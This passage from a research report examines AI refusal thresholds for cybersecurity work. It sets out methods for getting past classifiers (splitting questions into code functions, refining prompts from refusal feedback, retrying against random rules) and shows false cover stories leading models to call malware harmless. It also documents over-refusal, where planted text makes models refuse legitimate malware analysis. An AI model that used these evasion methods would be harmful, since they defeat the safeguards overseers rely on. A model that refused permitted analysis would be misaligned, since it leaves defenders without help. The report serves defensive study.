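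These rates are for finding and demonstrating flaws in software, so they don't carry over directly to malware analysis. Part of the difficulty is also in the task itself. When two experts rated the same proof of concept, they agreed on whether it was safe or risky only 82% of the time, so a model can hardly be precise about that boundary.

Separate filters vary just as much. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested three unnamed cloud platforms before 10 March 2025. The tests used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks, with every filter set to its strictest level.

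| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Jailbreaks blocked at input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 91% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 92% |

Suppose again that one request in 1,000 is misuse. Under the cost rule, moving from Platform 1 to Platform 2 is worthwhile if helping an attacker is at least 13 times as bad as refusing an honest user. Moving from Platform 2 to Platform 3 catches two more jailbreaks, a difference that could be chance, and blocks 125 more harmless prompts. That move is worthwhile only if helping an attacker is at least about 7,700 times as bad.

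The filters have probably changed since then, but their errors on code review are still relevant to security teams. Every harmless prompt that Platforms 1 and 2 blocked at input was a request to review code. Platform 3 blocked 25 code review requests and 95 maths questions.

### Remedies open to the developer

#### Training on harmless look-alikes

Developers have known for years that models refuse questions that only sound dangerous. Two public collections of such questions, XSTest and OR-Bench, let developers measure the problem, and they can train models to answer similar questions. This training aims to teach the model which differences between requests matter, so that it refuses fewer harmless requests without accepting more harmful ones.

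Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, found that models' internal representations don't separate malicious prompts well from harmless ones that resemble them. Their method adjusts those representations, and they report a better balance between safety and over-refusal than existing methods achieved. A careless adjustment could also make the model answer harmful requests. Developers should always measure both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests, since a model that answered everything would never over-refuse.

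XSTest-style look-alike questions, such as how to kill a computer process, are also unlikely to teach a model to handle planted triggers, because those questions are harmless in themselves. A planted request for weapons help is a real prohibited request, and it is safe to analyse only because it sits inside a malware sample. The training data would need to include whole files that contain such requests, each paired with a response that analyses the code without carrying out the requests.

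#### Answering the safe part

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals with GPT-5, released in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why. OpenAI's older model o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. It fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics at a distance but refused a blunter request for the same information.

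"Safe completion" training judges the answer instead. The model learns three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives a score for each attempt, the score is

$$r = h \times s,$$

where $h$ measures helpfulness and $s$ measures safety, both from 0 to 1. Consider a malware sample with planted weapons text. An answer that provided weapons help would have $s=0$ and score nothing. A bare refusal might have $s=1$ and $h=0.1$, for a score of 0.1. A correct analysis of the malware that ignored the planted request might score 0.9. These values are invented, but they show why the method could discourage induced refusals: an unnecessary refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it earns little.

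OpenAI compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained one. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In a separate test on biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This comparison is weaker evidence for the method because GPT-5 was also more capable than o3.

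The new training has three limitations for security teams. First, OpenAI's policy still calls for an outright refusal when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information is otherwise allowed. If the model mistakes planted text for the user's words, a harmful intention stated in that text could trigger this refusal. Second, a general answer may leave out details an analyst needs. Third, safe completions can't help when a separate classifier blocks the request first.

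*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives but deliberately leaves the boundary between answering and refusing unchanged. This is better for a person who can act on the explanation, but an automated scanner would still have no verdict.

#### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) screened inputs and outputs separately. Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, including an increase of no more than 5 percentage points on OR-Bench. It didn't base the thresholds on estimates of the harm from each kind of error. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

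Attackers got past the earlier classifiers by splitting a harmful question into pieces, in one example scattering the pieces through the functions of a program that they asked the model to analyse. To counter this, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that judges each part of the answer together with the request. The final version has two stages, like Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards: a probe that takes little compute monitors all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second classifier.

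In a month of real traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic compares that with 0.38% for the first version, but the older figure came from a different sample. The researchers' own version of the older system refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement was much smaller. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed more computing. The final system's clearest gains were in security, where testers found 0.005 serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts, down from 0.019, and in computing, where it needed only 3.5% as much as the older system.

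The 0.05% is almost irrelevant to a malware scanner. It is an average over general traffic for classifiers that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and hardly any of that traffic would have been malware with planted weapons text. The study doesn't measure the refusal rate on such files, which could be close to zero or close to 100%.

A classifier that reads the answer can detect that the model is only explaining a password stealer. But this classifier also checks the request alone before the model starts to answer, so planted text could still cause a block. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word is less likely to trigger it. This averaging may offer little protection against a long passage, such as the 99-line comment in the Hades malware.

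#### Treating a file as data

A developer can train a model to take instructions only from the user and the operator, and to treat a file's contents only as material to examine. This goes further than isolating the file in the pipeline, because the model itself learns the distinction. Some models are already fairly good at ignoring commands in files. In *ALIBI*, the study of disguised malware, explicit commands planted in 35 malicious programs never caused Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify one as harmless.

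A classifier needs the same distinction, but it is harder to provide. If the classifier ignored everything inside files, anyone could hide a prohibited question in a file and ask the model to answer it, much as in the attack on Anthropic's first classifiers. A safer design would pass alarming text in a file to the main model, then check that the answer doesn't carry out the hidden request. The provider would pay to generate answers that it then blocks, and the output check would have to be very reliable. No published test shows how often this design would prevent induced refusals.

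#### Authorisation that the model can rely on

In the student competition, requests that mentioned authorisation were refused more often. A written claim of authorisation deserves little weight, since an attacker can type it as easily as a defender. In an example from *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, three leading models refused one request and accepted another that asked for identical actions, only because the introductions differed. The framework therefore recommends ignoring stated intentions and judging the technical content.

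Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorisation into account, but note that in real security work it is explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role. A provider can do something similar by attaching a verified status to the account, outside the text of the request. In the earlier example, one request in 1,000 was misuse, and weapons text multiplied the odds by 50. If verification reduces misuse to one request in 100,000, the same text raises the probability of misuse to only about 0.05%. This is well below the 1% threshold for ordinary security questions, so the model should answer. But it is still 500 times the 0.0001% threshold for weapons, which helps explain why permission for cybersecurity work may not prevent refusals caused by weapons text.

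A team's verified status must also reach the agent through a channel that attackers can't imitate by writing text in the file. The agent reads what attackers wrote, and that can include claims of authorisation.

### When innocent context is false

All of these remedies make a model more willing to believe that alarming material has an innocent explanation, and an attacker can supply a false one. In *ALIBI*, researchers at 78ResearchLab in Seoul started with 50 malicious Windows programs, 35 of which Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified as malicious. They added a false but coherent account of each program as legitimate software, without changing what the program did. Gemini then called 30 of those 35 programs (85.7%) harmless.

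GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called any of the 35 programs harmless, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 71.4% of them less serious than "malicious", and Claude rated 42.9% that way. The attack may not have caused all the weaker verdicts, because the researchers chose the programs using only Gemini's original verdicts. On 40 malicious Linux programs, which fitted the cover story less well, Gemini called 40% harmless.

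The researchers then repeated the test on Gemini with the kind of cautious prompt they recommend, which warns the model to check a file's claims about itself. The share of malicious programs that Gemini called harmless fell from 82.9% in the repeat without the warning to 42.9% (15 of 35) with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an old model by late 2026, and the other two results suggest that newer models are harder to fool completely. The researchers also used one fixed method and had each model assess each file only once, so an attacker who revised the story after each failure might do better.

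A more cautious model would not necessarily fix this, because if it refused every program with a suspicious explanation, attackers could use such explanations to trigger refusals. *ALIBI* instead recommends checking claims with ordinary software. For example, a program can verify a digital signature and report to the model whether the claimed publisher is confirmed, unconfirmed or contradicted. The model then has a reason to accept honest context and reject false context. The researchers didn't test this part of their proposal.

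### Strict or loose thresholds

The best argument for strict thresholds is that harm from attacks is very uneven. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* notes that a small share of attacks causes much of the total damage, while defenders benefit from many ordinary requests. An average value of $C_m$ can therefore hide the rare attacks that do the most damage. A provider can also fix a refusal later, but it can't take back a working exploit.

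However, strict thresholds on single requests are easier to evade than they look because, according to the framework, an attacker can divide a job into small requests that each seem harmless. A defender sending one large log full of real attack commands can't make the request look harmless, because the commands are what the model has to examine. A strict threshold may therefore stop the defender more reliably than the attacker. It also gives attackers an easy way to cause refusals, and developers miss this problem when they measure over-refusal only on ordinary traffic.

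For cybersecurity, the evidence favours a looser refusal threshold for requests to explain code, malware and logs. These answers usually give an attacker little, and capable open-weight models already provide them. The case for refusing to write working exploits for unverified users is much stronger, especially while hosted models are more capable than open-weight ones. For weapons, the possible harm justifies refusing to give answers that reveal even a little, but not refusing to analyse malware because someone put a prohibited request inside it.

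### Keeping the rules secret or changing them

Secrecy about safeguards makes some attacks harder, as Zhang and colleagues found when they attacked safeguards without seeing the parameters. But attackers can guess a trigger as obvious as weapons text even if the developer hides what its safeguards refuse.

Each visible refusal also gives an attacker information. In an experiment in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025), a filter rejected 88% of malicious requests in the first round. The attacker used those refusals to improve the requests and succeeded every time by the fifth round. An attacker who wants to cause refusals can use the same signal by keeping whatever text triggers one. Hiding refusals would remove the signal, but honest customers would not know that a file had gone unexamined. A provider can keep the exact parameters and thresholds private and still report every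 refusal with a general reason.

If a provider varies its refusal rules at random between requests, a defender blocked by a trigger can get an answer by retrying, but so can someone seeking prohibited help. Suppose each person's request has a one-in-two chance of being refused each time. Either person then has a 94% chance of getting an answer within four tries, since $1-0.5^4 \approx 0.94$. Giving each customer a fixed set of rules would stop people from getting prohibited help by retrying, but retrying would no longer help the defender either. If an attacker planted three different triggers and each worked on a random half of customers, at least one would work on about 88% of them.

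Occasional changes are more useful, because a trigger the attacker tested may no longer work reliably by the time a victim scans the file. But they also force defenders to retest their systems, and they don't remove the most obvious trigger if weapons text stays blocked everywhere.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

A remedy that stops current triggers may fail once attackers know about it. Studies of these remedies vary greatly in how thoroughly they test them against attacks, and none includes an attacker who adapts to the remedy to cause refusals.

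| Remedy | Test against someone seeking harmful help or a false verdict | Test against someone trying to cause refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-exchange classifiers | Yes, about 1,736 hours of human attempts | None |
| Safe completions | Fixed prompts, with no adapting attacker | None |
| Warning prompt in *ALIBI* | One fixed method | None |
| Random changes and protective prompts, in Zhang and colleagues' study | None | Attack strings built without the defence in place |
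| Verified authorisation | Simulated attack operations, with no adapting attacker | None |

Even in the strongest test, everyone was trying to get weapons information, and nobody was paid for making the classifier block an honest request. The human testers of Anthropic's final system found one serious weakness but no single method for getting detailed answers to all eight of their target questions. Experts outside the paid testing programme had found such a method for an earlier version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

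A developer could measure how easily attackers can trigger refusals by running a second contest alongside the usual jailbreak contest. Each participant would receive malware samples and harmless files, and could change only the parts that don't affect how a file runs. The developer would pay for every change that made the model refuse an analyst's ordinary question, then compare the results before and after each adjustment to the threshold. It would need to run both contests on the same versions of the model, because a model that never refused anything would do well in the second contest.
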